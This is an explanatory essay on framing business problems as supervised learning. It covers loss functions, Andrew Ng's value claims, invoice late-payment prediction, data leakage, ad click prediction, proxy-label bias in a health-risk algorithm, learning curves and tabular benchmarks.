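# Framing Business Problems as Supervised Learning: Where It Works and What It Leaves Out

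## What supervised learning is and what is claimed for it

Supervised learning is a form of machine learning, in which software works out a rule from data instead of a programmer writing it. It starts from past cases with known answers. A computer searches for a rule that reproduces those answers as closely as possible, then applies the rule to new cases. For a spam filter, the past cases are emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Lenders use the same method to predict whether an applicant will repay, and websites use it to predict whether a visitor will click on an advertisement.

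Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces supervised learning to 1957, when Rosenblatt developed the perceptron (a program that learns to separate two classes of example), and to the 1970s, when Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave the theory its modern form. For about a decade, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and later became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, has told business audiences that nearly all the economic value of machine learning comes from supervised learning. He also expects businesses to use it for many more tasks.

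### From past cases to a rule

A lender might have records of 50,000 old loans. Each loan is an example. Its features are what the lender knew about the applicant on the day of the decision, such as income and existing debts, and its label is the recorded outcome, "repaid" or "did not repay". Facts learned later cannot be features, because the lender won't have them when deciding on the next applicant. The task is called classification when the label is a category, as it is here, and regression when the label is a number, such as a house's sale price.

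A model is a rule, written f, that turns features into a predicted label. Training means picking one rule from a very large set of candidates, such as every straight line through the data or every setting of the weights in a neural network. To pick, the computer needs a measure of how bad a wrong prediction is, called the loss. For regression, a common choice is the squared loss, ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the true label and ŷ the predicted one. If a house sells for $200,000 and the model predicted $210,000, the loss is 50, counting in thousands of dollars. If the model predicted $230,000, the loss is 450, so tripling the error multiplies the loss by nine.

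Many practitioners use the logistic loss for yes-or-no labels. It converts the model's raw score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A loan with a score of 2 has a predicted 88% chance of repayment, so the loss is 0.13 if the borrower repays and 2.13 if not. Confident mistakes increase the loss far more than hesitant ones.

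Training looks for the rule with the smallest average loss over the past examples:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of examples, x_i and y_i are the features and label of example i, ℓ is the loss, and 𝓕 is the set of candidate rules. But the lender already knows how its old loans turned out. It wants a rule with a small expected loss on loans it has not yet made:

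$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big]$$

The symbol p stands for the distribution, which is how often each combination of features and label occurs. Nobody knows p, so supervised learning must use the average over past examples instead.

That average can make a bad rule look good. A lookup table that stores every old loan has zero loss on those loans but gives no answer for a new applicant. A bad rule can also do well by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of choosing an archer for a competition by letting many archers take one trial shot each and sending the one with the best shot, who may well be a poor archer who happened to hit the bull's-eye. If a computer tries 1,000 unrelated rules on ten past cases, and each rule is no better than a coin toss, the chance that at least one gets all ten right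 is about 62%.

The standard protection is a held-out test. The team sets some examples aside before training and measures the average loss on them afterwards. The rule that fit the training examples by luck is right only half the time on these. The test works only if nobody uses its result to choose between models. A team that tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best test score is again selecting partly for luck.

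The test also depends on an assumption that it cannot check. The usual definition, as in *Machine Learning* (2025), assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same distribution p and one case's label carries no information about another's. A recession breaks the independence because many borrowers fail together. For a lender, "same distribution" means that next year's applicants resemble last year's and that applicants with the same features repay as often as before. The held-out loans come from the same old records as the training loans, so a model can pass the test and still fail on next year's applicants.

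### Ng's claim and his evidence for it

In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, Ng described software that takes an input A and returns a simple response B. He developed the idea in a talk to Stanford's business school, which Lynch (2017) wrote up for the school that March. In the transcript of the talk, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, Ng put the value of AI at tens and maybe hundreds of billions of dollars of market capitalisation. He credited almost all of it to supervised learning, "at least today, and the future may be different". His examples included a spam filter, speech recognition and translation, and he said predicting clicks on advertisements was possibly the most lucrative application.

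In the talk, he also described a rule of thumb he gave product managers at Baidu: if a typical person can do a task with at most one second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. He tied the rule to human ability because a task that people can do is at least feasible, people can supply the labels, and people can explain what went wrong when the software errs. He called the rule imperfect and named exceptions such as book recommendations, where the software has seen far more data than any person could. He said other kinds of machine learning were mostly still in the research phase, while supervised learning alone offered a fairly clear roadmap for transforming several industries.

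The claim became stronger as it was repeated. In an interview for McKinsey's *How artificial intelligence and data add value to businesses*, Ng again said "almost all". Coursera's *AI is the New Electricity for Business & Society*, a blog post about another of his talks, dropped the "almost". In an interview on the site of Landing AI, a company he founded, Ng credited supervised learning with 99% of the recent wave of economic value from AI. In his introductory online course, he gives the same figure for machine learning as a whole.

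Ng offers no calculation for the 99%. He lists applications, most of them from the Stanford talk, and in the course he presents the number as his opinion. One lesson of the course, *Applications of machine learning*, cites a study by the consultancy McKinsey that forecasts AI will add $13 trillion a year in value by 2030, but that total doesn't show how much value comes from each technique. The closest thing to a measurement is Ng's estimate, in a 2023 Stanford talk, *Opportunities in AI*, that supervised learning can be worth more than $100 billion a year to a single company like Google.

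To check whether supervised learning earns 99% of the money made from machine learning, someone would have to decide how much of an advertising platform's revenue comes from the click model and how much from the auction, the sales staff or the audience. They would also have to decide whether to count chatbots as supervised learning. In the 2023 talk Ng counted generative AI separately, although he explained that predicting the next word, which is the core of such systems, is itself supervised learning. It seems best to treat the 99% as the impression of someone who has seen an unusual number of commercial projects. The weaker claim that supervised learning dominated up to the early 2020s is quite plausible given the size of online advertising alone.

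Ng also describes a problem that does not suit supervised learning, the autonomous helicopter that he and his colleagues flew at Stanford. Supervised learning would need a label giving the best movement of the controls for each position and speed of the aircraft, which is very hard to specify. Ng, Kim and colleagues instead fitted a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls and used it for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Earlier researchers had tried supervised learning with a small plane, according to *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM* on a later helicopter paper. They treated each action of an expert pilot as a correct label, and the resulting rules failed badly whenever a disturbance put the plane into a state that the training flights had not covered.

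Part of the helicopter project was ordinary prediction, since the model of the aircraft's responses was built from recorded flights. But the records did not show the right action to take. Much the same problem arises in ordinary business decisions such as pricing. A firm's records show what customers did at the price it charged, but not which price would have been best.

### Which tasks suit the method

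While Ng was describing where the value had come from, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell were trying to identify which tasks could come next. Their 2017 *Science* article, *What can machine learning do?*, lists eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, mainly supervised learning.

Half of the criteria concern the data and the goal. The task should map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs. Large digital data sets of input-output pairs should exist or be possible to create. There should be clear feedback and a clear measure of success. The relation between input and output should change slowly, at least compared with how fast new examples arrive. Spam filters keep up with spammers, they note, partly because so much new email comes in.

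The remaining criteria are that the task requires no long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge, no detailed explanation of each decision, and no physical dexterity, and that some error is tolerable. Some of these criteria are dated. Long chains of reasoning were out of reach in 2017 but are routine for the leading models of 2026. The criteria about data have held up better because they depend on what information the examples contain, and a better learning algorithm cannot add information that nobody recorded.

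Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list has two gaps that matter for business use. They warn that a learned correlation might not capture a causal effect, but only in a remark under their first criterion. They also have no criterion about cases whose outcomes nobody ever sees, or about models whose use changes the outcomes.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who repeat Ng's figure may have any of three quite different things in mind.

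Ng nearly always makes the historical claim that most of the value firms have so far earned from machine learning came through supervised learning. In 2023 he expected generative AI to much more than double in value within three years, so supervised learning's share needs to be measured again before anyone applies the claim to 2026. Even if the claim is entirely right, it is weak evidence about tasks that firms have not yet tackled. At Baidu, product managers looked for tasks that fit the one-second rule. Their success shows that such tasks are valuable, but not how common they are.

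The broader prediction claim is that most commercial prediction tasks reduce to supervised learning, given enough labelled examples. Ng's explanation of why AI has spread so unevenly supports this claim. In the 2023 talk he argued that a web company can pay a hundred engineers to build one system because it serves a billion users, whereas other industries have tens of thousands of projects worth perhaps $5 million each, such as checking from photographs whether a factory has spread the cheese evenly on its pizzas. On this account the obstacle is the cost of customising each system, and cheaper tools will remove it. But if many of the remaining tasks lack usable labels or a stable pattern, cheaper tools will mostly help companies build bad models faster.

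Ng's own description of a self-driving car counts against the final, general claim that most business problems reduce to supervised learning. In the car, supervised learning estimates where the other vehicles and pedestrians are, while separate components predict where they will go, plan a path and steer. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell argue that a system can help lawyers sort documents for a case but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or devising a strategy. A supervised model may therefore be part of the solution to most business problems without being all of it.

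### Seven conditions

Critics of automated decisions have catalogued the ways prediction can fail to produce benefits. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) describe recurring flaws in systems that make decisions by optimising predictive accuracy. They consider these flaws hard to fix by technical means and would treat every such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, are less sweeping and report that some deployed systems have helped and others have not, even when the model was accurate on its training data. Both papers are mainly about public institutions, but the same assumptions are at issue in commerce. Those assumptions and the definition of supervised learning yield seven conditions. The prediction claim needs all of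 them except the third and fourth, which apply once a firm also wants a decision.

1. The firm can record the quantity it wants to know as a label. Loan repayment qualifies. Hiring is harder, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell point out, because the true answer is difficult to obtain.
2. There are enough examples, and the features carry enough information to predict the label. Ng's own doubtful case is the stock market, where he suspects that prediction may just be impossible.
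3. Knowing the quantity settles what to do. Schools in Wisconsin received warnings about pupils at risk of dropping out, and an observational study that Liu and colleagues cite found weak or no effects on the pupils' success. Even a correct warning leaves open what the school should do about it.
4. The firm does not have to estimate what its action does to the outcome. A customer's probability of leaving is one quantity. The difference that a discount makes to that probability, the treatment effect, is another, and a firm can know the first very well and the second not at all.
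5. Labels exist for the kinds of case the firm has to decide. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.
6. Future cases resemble past ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a widely used hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital.
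7. Using the model does not alter the outcomes it predicts. If an online shop puts the products with the highest predicted sales at the top of the page, those products sell more because they are at the top, and the next round of training data will record the extra sales as if they were demand.

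## How a business task becomes inputs and labels

A company that sends out thousands of invoices a month wants to know which customers will pay late, so that its staff can call them in time. Stated this way, the problem has no features or labels. Someone has to decide what one example is, what counts as late, when the prediction happens, and which facts the company had at that point. These choices take more business knowledge and common sense than programming, as do several stages of the process described in O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Business Problems and Data Science Solutions*.

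### From an invoice to a labelled example

Suppose the company wants to predict which invoices its customers will pay more than 30 days late. It has to choose a unit, the thing that each example describes. The unit could be a customer or a month, but an invoice is the natural choice because each one has its own amount, due date and payment date. A customer who receives 40 invoices a year then supplies 40 examples instead of one. These examples give less information than 40 unrelated ones, because a customer who runs short of cash will pay many invoices late. Collectors phone customers, so the company also has to combine the predictions for each customer afterwards.

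The company also has to choose when to make the prediction. If it predicts on the day it issues the invoice, it can still change the payment terms or plan an early call. A prediction on the due date would probably be more accurate, because by then the customer may have disputed the bill or fallen behind on another one. But it would leave the company less time to act.

The label is "yes" if the customer still has not paid in full more than 30 days after the due date, and "no" otherwise. Real payment records complicate this rule. *Optimize Cash Collection* (Appel, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) used 175,552 invoices from the Latin American business of a multinational bank, and counted an invoice as late only if payment came more than five days after the due date, because the bank's system needed time to process payments. Without that allowance, some customers who paid on the due date would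 have been labeled late.

A yes-or-no label loses some information, since a customer who pays 31 days late gets the same label as one who never pays. *Predictive Modeling for Collections of Accounts Receivable* (Zeng, Boier-Martin and colleagues, 2007), by an IBM team, covers the same task. Appel and colleagues report that the team's later version used four classes: on time, up to 30 days late, 31 to 60 days late, and more than 60 days late.

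Another option is to split the question between two models. Koptev, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Invoice Dilution in Supply Chain Finance with Leakage-Free Two-Stage Models*, studied buyers who pay less than they had approved. One model predicts whether there will be a shortfall, and another predicts its size for the invoices that the first model flags. They had 4.8 million records and trained new models for each of seven overlapping periods. In each period, given one invoice with a shortfall and one without, the first model gave the one with the shortfall a higher score about 92% of the time. The errors in the predicted amounts added up to about 17% of the total shortfall.

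Whichever form the company picks, the label records what customers did while collectors were making their usual calls, not what they would have done without the calls.

The label also takes time to arrive. If customers have 30 days to pay, the company can't be sure that an invoice is more than 30 days late until 61 days after issue. If the customer pays before then, the company knows immediately that the label is "no". Say the company issues 1,000 invoices in December, and customers will eventually pay 100 of them more than 30 days late. By 1 January, customers have paid 300, which are all labeled "no", and the other 700 have no label yet. A team that trains on every invoice with a known label will add 300 promptly paid invoices from December and none of the late ones, and the model will learn that recent invoices are safe. The team should leave out every invoice issued in the last 61 days,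 including those that customers have already paid.

### Which facts can be features

Very little information is specific to a new invoice on the day it is issued. Microsoft's *The Late Payment Prediction Extension*, the documentation for an add-on to its Business Central software, lists the invoice's amount and the number of days the customer has to pay as the first inputs. Most of the others summarise the customer's other invoices: how many the customer has paid, how many of those were late, how many are outstanding or overdue, the average number of days late, and ratios between these figures. The list has no information about the customer itself, such as its industry or accounts.

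The list includes whether the company has applied a credit memo (a refund or correction) to the invoice. Companies usually do this after they issue the invoice, so a model that predicts on the issue date should not use this feature, though it is a good one for a prediction made a month later.

Appel and colleagues summarised only the previous three months of each bank customer's history, because they found that a short history worked about as well as a long one. New customers had no history, so the team had to fill in the missing values. They could use zero for totals, but a zero for the average number of days late would have marked an unknown customer as a perfect payer, so they used the mean of the other customers.

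Small firms have so few invoices that they have little payment history for nearly every customer. *Financial Management System for SMEs* (2025) uses a separate model for each business and adds moving averages of recent payment delays as inputs. Microsoft starts every firm on a standard model trained on data from a range of small and medium-sized businesses, and a firm can train its own once it has enough paid and late invoices. If the model's quality is too low, the firm cannot turn on predictions manually.

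### Leakage

The company's database records how many reminders the company sent about each old invoice. Customers paid most invoices with three reminders late, because the company only sends a third reminder when payment is overdue. A model that uses the reminder count would do extremely well on a held-out test, since the held-out invoices come from the same database and include the same count. But when the company issues a new invoice, the count is always zero, so it can't help the model predict whether the customer will pay late.

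Practitioners call this leakage. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. C3 AI, a software company, retells a case from IBM, where a team built a model to predict which companies would buy IBM's products. The strongest features came from the companies' websites. But the team had collected the website data in 2010, when it trained the model, and existing customers' pages named the IBM products they had already bought. The team noticed the mistake when it looked at which features carried the most weight. It is good practice to check those features and ask whether each would have had the same value at the moment of prediction.

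Leakage through customer history is harder to spot. Suppose a customer receives one invoice on 1 February, due on 3 March, and another on 1 March. On 1 March nobody knows when the customer will pay the first invoice. By December the database shows that the payment came 40 days late, and a careless query will include that late payment in the customer's record for 1 March. Koptev and colleagues computed each history only from invoices with an earlier date. That is necessary but not enough, because the company must also have known the outcome of the earlier invoice when it issued the new one. The safest method is to rebuild the record as it stood on each issue date.

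Trained researchers make these mistakes regularly. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University web page by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists 41 papers from 30 fields that found such errors, affecting 648 studies in total. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in several prominent papers on forecasting civil wars, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Their count covers only science, but there is little reason to think that companies do better, since outsiders rarely check their models.

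### Testing on later months

Even without leakage, a random held-out test would overstate the invoice model's performance. It would put invoices from the same customer and the same week in both the training and test sets, so the model would be tested on a period it had partly seen in training. In use, it has to make predictions for the next month.

The test set should therefore come from later months than the training set. Appel and colleagues trained on invoices from August 2017 to July 2018, used the next four months to choose between models, and tested on December 2018 to June 2019. The share of late invoices fell from 69% in the training period to 53% in the test period. A random split would have hidden this change, because about 65% of invoices in both sets would have been late. In another split, a model trained on invoices from March to August 2018 correctly classified 77% of invoices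 from the first half of 2019. Calling every invoice late would have been correct for 51% of them.

Because the labels are delayed, the team should also limit its training data by date. To simulate a model that goes into service on 1 January 2026, it should train only on invoices issued by 1 November 2025, whose outcomes it would have known on 1 January.

Comparing the model with a stronger baseline than "always late" also helps. Martikainen's master's thesis on invoices from a Finnish business-software product, *Predicting late payment of sales invoices*, used a rule based only on the customer's own earlier invoices, with the most weight on recent ones. The machine learning models narrowly beat this rule. Much of such a model's accuracy seems to come from how the customer paid the last few invoices, so a company that already tracks this might gain less than the 77% suggests.

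### The same form in other tasks

Other business tasks fit the same form once someone has chosen the unit and the label.

| Task | One example | Features at the moment of prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | One product in one shop for one week | Past sales, price, season, planned promotions | Units sold that week |
| Ranking search results | One query paired with one page | Words in both, past popularity of the page | A click, or a person's grade for relevance |
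| Recommending products | One customer paired with one product | The customer's earlier purchases, the product's type and price | Whether the customer bought it |
| Pricing a used car | One car | Make, age, mileage, condition | Sale price |
| Inspecting parts | One photograph of one part | The pixels | An inspector's verdict, sound or defective |

Ranking looks the least like prediction because its output is a list. To frame it as prediction, a model predicts a number for each pair of query and page, and the system sorts the pages by that number. Because the model scores each page without considering the others, two nearly identical pages can take the top two places, even though a reader who has seen one has no use for the other.

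The labels can also be imperfect measures of what the business wants to predict. Units sold equal demand only if the shop did not run out, and sale prices exist only for cars that sold.

### Advertising clicks

Ng called click prediction possibly the most lucrative application of supervised learning, and few commercial tasks fit supervised learning so well. Each example is an impression, one showing of one ad to one person. The label is whether the person clicked, which the website records automatically and almost at once. *ML-DCN* (2026) describes Pinterest's ad system, which uses thousands of features to predict the probability that an impression leads to a click.

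Where advertisers pay per click, platforms usually order ads by predicted click rate times the advertiser's bid, according to *CTR Prediction on Alibaba's Taobao Advertising Dataset* (2025). *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes the model behind Google's search ads, gives the hypothetical example of a search for "yarn for sale" and two ads with predicted click rates of 15.3% and 10.4%. If the first advertiser bids 50 cents a click and the second 80 cents, Google can expect 7.7 cents from showing the first ad and 8.3 cents from the second, so the second goes on top. If the model overestimated the first ad's click rate by a tenth, that ad would appear to be worth 8.4 cents and the order would flip. The model's probabilities therefore have to be accurate, not just in the right order.

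By 2022 Google's click-prediction model had billions of weights, had trained on more than 100 billion examples, and made well over 100,000 predictions a second. It trains on click labels with the logistic loss, which a lender might also use for repayment. Anil and colleagues keep no separate test set. The model predicts each new example before training on it, so every example first serves as a test on future data. This works because click labels arrive quickly, whereas an invoice model run the same way would always be two months behind.

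Clicks are rare, but the logs are so large that this hardly matters. *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a log from an international e-commerce platform in which people clicked on 2.5% of 513 million impressions, or about 13 million. Google has so much data that its engineers drop many of the impressions without a click and give the remaining ones more weight to compensate.

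Online advertising brings in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and its ranking and bidding systems depend on such predictions (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *LFM4Ads*). *LFM4Ads* describes a model at the Chinese internet company Tencent that learns from content and ads across the whole platform and passes what it has learned to smaller models. The paper reports that this model raised the value of goods sold through the platform by 2.45%, and Tencent's annual revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. *X-split Argus* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, a seven-day test that randomly assigned users to either a new click model or the old one. The test ran in one part of an ad-bidding system that handles about half of the system's traffic, or roughly 100,000 requests a second. The new model produced 2.96% more clicks, and 4.65% more value for advertisers from the same budget.

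These numbers come from the companies that built the models, and a week is a short test. They also measure only the gain from slightly improving an already good model, so adding them up wouldn't give the total value of click prediction. Still, if a single improvement is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to one company, Ng's estimate of more than $100 billion a year for a company like Google does not look absurd.

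### When the label stands in for something else

A platform that charges per click earns money from the click itself, but the advertiser wants purchases. For the advertiser, a click is only a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Whether the ad caused the purchase is a separate question. Proxies are common in business data because companies have only the data their systems happen to record.

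A well-known case of a proxy going wrong is a commercial health-risk algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) recounts the study and reanalyses its data. American health systems used the algorithm to choose who would enter programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places were limited, so the algorithm was meant to identify the patients with the greatest need. Health systems record spending but do not record need as a single number, so the algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs instead.

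Obermeyer's team had data on both costs and health, which showed that Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients. Because of unequal access to care, white patients were more likely to seek treatment, and so cost more than Black patients who were just as ill. The algorithm could therefore predict costs quite accurately and still choose the wrong people. When the researchers changed the label to a more direct measure of need, the choices became more accurate and more equal.

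Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding features to a model trained on a flawed label can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters. Suppose a health programme wants to predict patients' need but trains its model on cost. Two equally sick patients each have a need of 5 on some scale. One lives near a good hospital and will cost 8, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost 2. A model that sees only their current health predicts a cost of 5 for both. With last year's spending as an added feature, the model correctly predicts 8 and 2. Its average squared error on cost falls from 9 to 0, but its average squared error on need rises from 0 to 9.

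The general result concerns a model that already has features X and gains a new feature Z. Let D be the amount by which Z moves the prediction for a given case, and let Y be the true outcome. If the model predicts the proxy as well as its features allow, then, slightly rearranged, the theorem is:

$$\text{change in squared error on } Y \;=\; \mathbb{E}[D^2] \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(D, Y \mid X)\big]$$

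The first term adds to the error whenever the new feature changes any prediction. The second term is the benefit, which is large when the feature raises predictions for cases whose true outcome is high compared with other cases that have the same X. If the label is the true outcome, the average covariance is exactly E[D²], so the error falls by E[D²] and an informative feature always helps. If the feature is unrelated to the true outcome once X is known, the covariance is zero and the error rises by E[D²], as it did with the two patients. If the feature moves predictions in the wrong direction, the error rises by more than E[D²].

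This damage occurs only when the proxy differs systematically from the true outcome. If the proxy is the true outcome plus random noise, extra features help as usual.

The effect shows up in the health data too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict costs from 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and another using only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model chose more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also chose more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy, so the exact sizes of the gaps are less reliable than their direction.

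Companies can still have good reason to use proxies. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) defend them in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* because the true label is often too scarce to learn from. They cite Dalessandro and colleagues' 2015 study of online advertising, where few people buy but many more visit the brand's website. Models trained on site visits were remarkably good at predicting who would buy.

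An advertiser that wants purchases may do better to train its model on site visits, which are more common. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 buys and one in 50 visits the site. In a group of 10,000 people who are twice as likely as average to do either, the advertiser should expect two purchases instead of one, a difference that luck could easily produce. It should also expect 400 visits instead of 200, which luck would almost never produce. Visits are a slightly wrong target, but the model can learn from them when purchases are too rare. The advertiser only needs to rank people to choose whom to show an ad, so visits work as long as the people most likely to visit are generally also the most likely to buy. If the site also attracts students and job applicants, the ranking gets worse.

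The advertiser can check whether this has happened, because a few hundred purchases may be too few to train on but enough to test with. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly recommend that when the true label is expensive, it be collected for a small sample and used to decide which features to keep. A health system could do this by examining some of its patients.

Sometimes the true outcome can't be sampled. Courts use risk scores trained on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Nobody has a reliable record of undetected crime, so when the same researchers studied 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county, they had to simulate true offending. Adding a feature for whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area made the score worse under some assumptions about how crime varies between neighbourhoods and better under others.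 The choice of features therefore has to rest on one of those assumptions.

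## How many labelled examples are enough

An advertiser with a few hundred recorded purchases has too few labels to train on, while Google trains its click model on more than 100 billion. Most firms are somewhere in between and have to decide whether more labels are worth paying for. That depends on how much of a model's error comes from having too few examples, and how much would remain no matter how many were added.

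### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error on held-out cases against the number of examples it trained on. In a very simple case the curve follows from arithmetic. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants with a certain set of features repay. The lender does not know this figure, so it looks up the share of past borrowers with those features who repaid, and uses that share as its prediction for the next applicant. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and the lender has n such borrowers, the expected squared error (without the factor of ½) is:

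$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat p)^2\big] \;=\; p(1-p) \;+\; \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Here p is the true 90% and p̂ is the lender's estimate of it. The first term is 0.09. Even a lender that knew p exactly would have this error, because it cannot tell from the features whether the next applicant will repay or default. The second term is the error added by estimating p from limited records. It is 0.009 with 10 borrowers and 0.00009 with 1,000, so the curve drops quickly and then is almost flat just above 0.09.

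The same split holds for any model trained with the squared loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2\big]$$

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. More examples reduce only the learning error, and may not bring it to zero. If the true pattern is a curve and every candidate rule is a straight line, some learning error remains however many examples there are.

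A model with more to estimate needs more examples. If the true pattern is linear, a linear model with d weights trained on n examples has a learning error of roughly d/n times the irreducible error. With 100 weights, learning error adds about a tenth to the irreducible error at 1,000 examples and about a hundredth at 10,000.

Irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of features. Suppose the lender finds that half of its 90% group are salaried applicants, of whom 99% repay, and half are self-employed, of whom 81% repay. Adding employment type as a feature lowers the error floor from 0.09 to 0.082, which more loan records alone could not do.

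A team can draw its own learning curve by fitting models to a quarter, a half and all of its training records, and testing each one on the same held-out cases. If the error is still falling when all the records are used, more labels will help. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on new features or a more flexible model. Ng's one-second tasks, such as spotting a scratch in a photograph, tend to have a very low minimum error because the answer is visible in the input, so more labels can keep reducing the error for a long time.

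### Rare events

The total number of examples is a poor guide when one of the labels is rare. A company with 100,000 payments, 0.1% of them fraudulent, has 100 frauds. If it holds out 20% of the payments for testing, it has 80 frauds to train on and 20 to test on. Say the model catches 16 of the 20, a detection rate of 80%. The usual 95% margin on that figure is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.175$$

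So the true rate could be about 18 points higher or lower, from 62% to 98%. This formula is crude for so few cases, and the more accurate Wilson interval gives 58% to 92%. Either way, the company cannot tell whether its model misses two frauds in five or one in twelve, and a rival model that catches 18 of the 20 may be no better.

The test set also has 19,980 legitimate payments, so the company can measure the false alarm rate precisely. If the model wrongly flags 1% of them, the margin of error is only 0.14 percentage points. That is still about 200 false alarms for 16 frauds caught. Collecting more legitimate payments would not narrow the margin on the detection rate.

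To get that margin down to 5 points, the company needs about 246 frauds in the test set. With the same 20% split, that means 1.23 million payments. Halving the margin again would take four times as many.

Cross-validation is a cheaper option. The company divides its payments into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. All 100 frauds then count towards the detection rate, and the margin of error falls to about 8 points. However, some of the models train on payments made after the ones they are tested on, so the company is no longer testing only on months later than the training data.

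### Outcomes that stay hard to predict

For some outcomes, most of the prediction error remains even with very large data sets. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, drew on a long-running study of thousands of American families with a child born around 2000. Hundreds of researchers used data from the child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades. The best entries were only modestly more accurate than a four-variable linear model designed by an expert in the field.

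To test whether those six outcomes were unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. They measured R², the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

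The complex models also predicted only slightly better than simple ones. The median gain in R² over a regression on a single feature was 0.01. Height at fifteen was one of the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did equally well.

Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families and more than 15,000 features, so learning error could account for much of the remaining error. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch challenge with far more data, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some entries used models trained on government registers covering 4 million people, and others used models trained on a survey with known outcomes for 987.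 Entries were scored by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect model scores 1.

The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. The register model barely improved with data on more than about 100,000 people. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. After the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, so 987 survey responses were at least as useful for prediction as 4 million register entries.

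Much of the survey's advantage came from one question, whether people intended to have a child. A regression on that answer alone scored 0.64 and outperformed most of the entries.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any model could have reached. They created a synthetic population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intention and chance, and everyone acted on their intention. Chance determined how long each couple took to conceive, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. A model that knew each person's age, partnership and intention scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey version, depending on how many unplanned births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The gap between 0.76 and this range could come from missing features, or from chance in other parts of people's lives, such as a separation or a lost job.

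Businesses usually predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier than predicting three or six years ahead. But their records are much more like the Dutch registers than like the survey. A subscription company whose learning curve has flattened might gain more by asking a thousand customers whether they plan to renew than by adding another million rows of billing data.

### Pretrained models for tables and time series

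A pretrained model has already learned from broad data, so it can reduce learning error without new labels from the firm. The best-known one for tables is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables with some of the labels hidden. A firm gives the network labelled rows along with the rows that need predictions, and the network fills in the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights.

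The established method for tables is gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used versions. TabArena, an open-source benchmark, compares the two approaches on 51 tables with up to 100,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that these tables were selected from 1,053 candidates.

In one set of results in *TabAbax* (2026), TabPFN-2.6 with default settings was rated 1,174 and the best tuned version of CatBoost 1,169. The margins of error are more than 20 points, so the two are tied, but CatBoost needed tuning for each table. Newer models do much better. On the full leaderboard of 99 methods, Kumo-Tabular won 95% of its pairwise comparisons and EXAONE-Tabular 87%, both with default settings.

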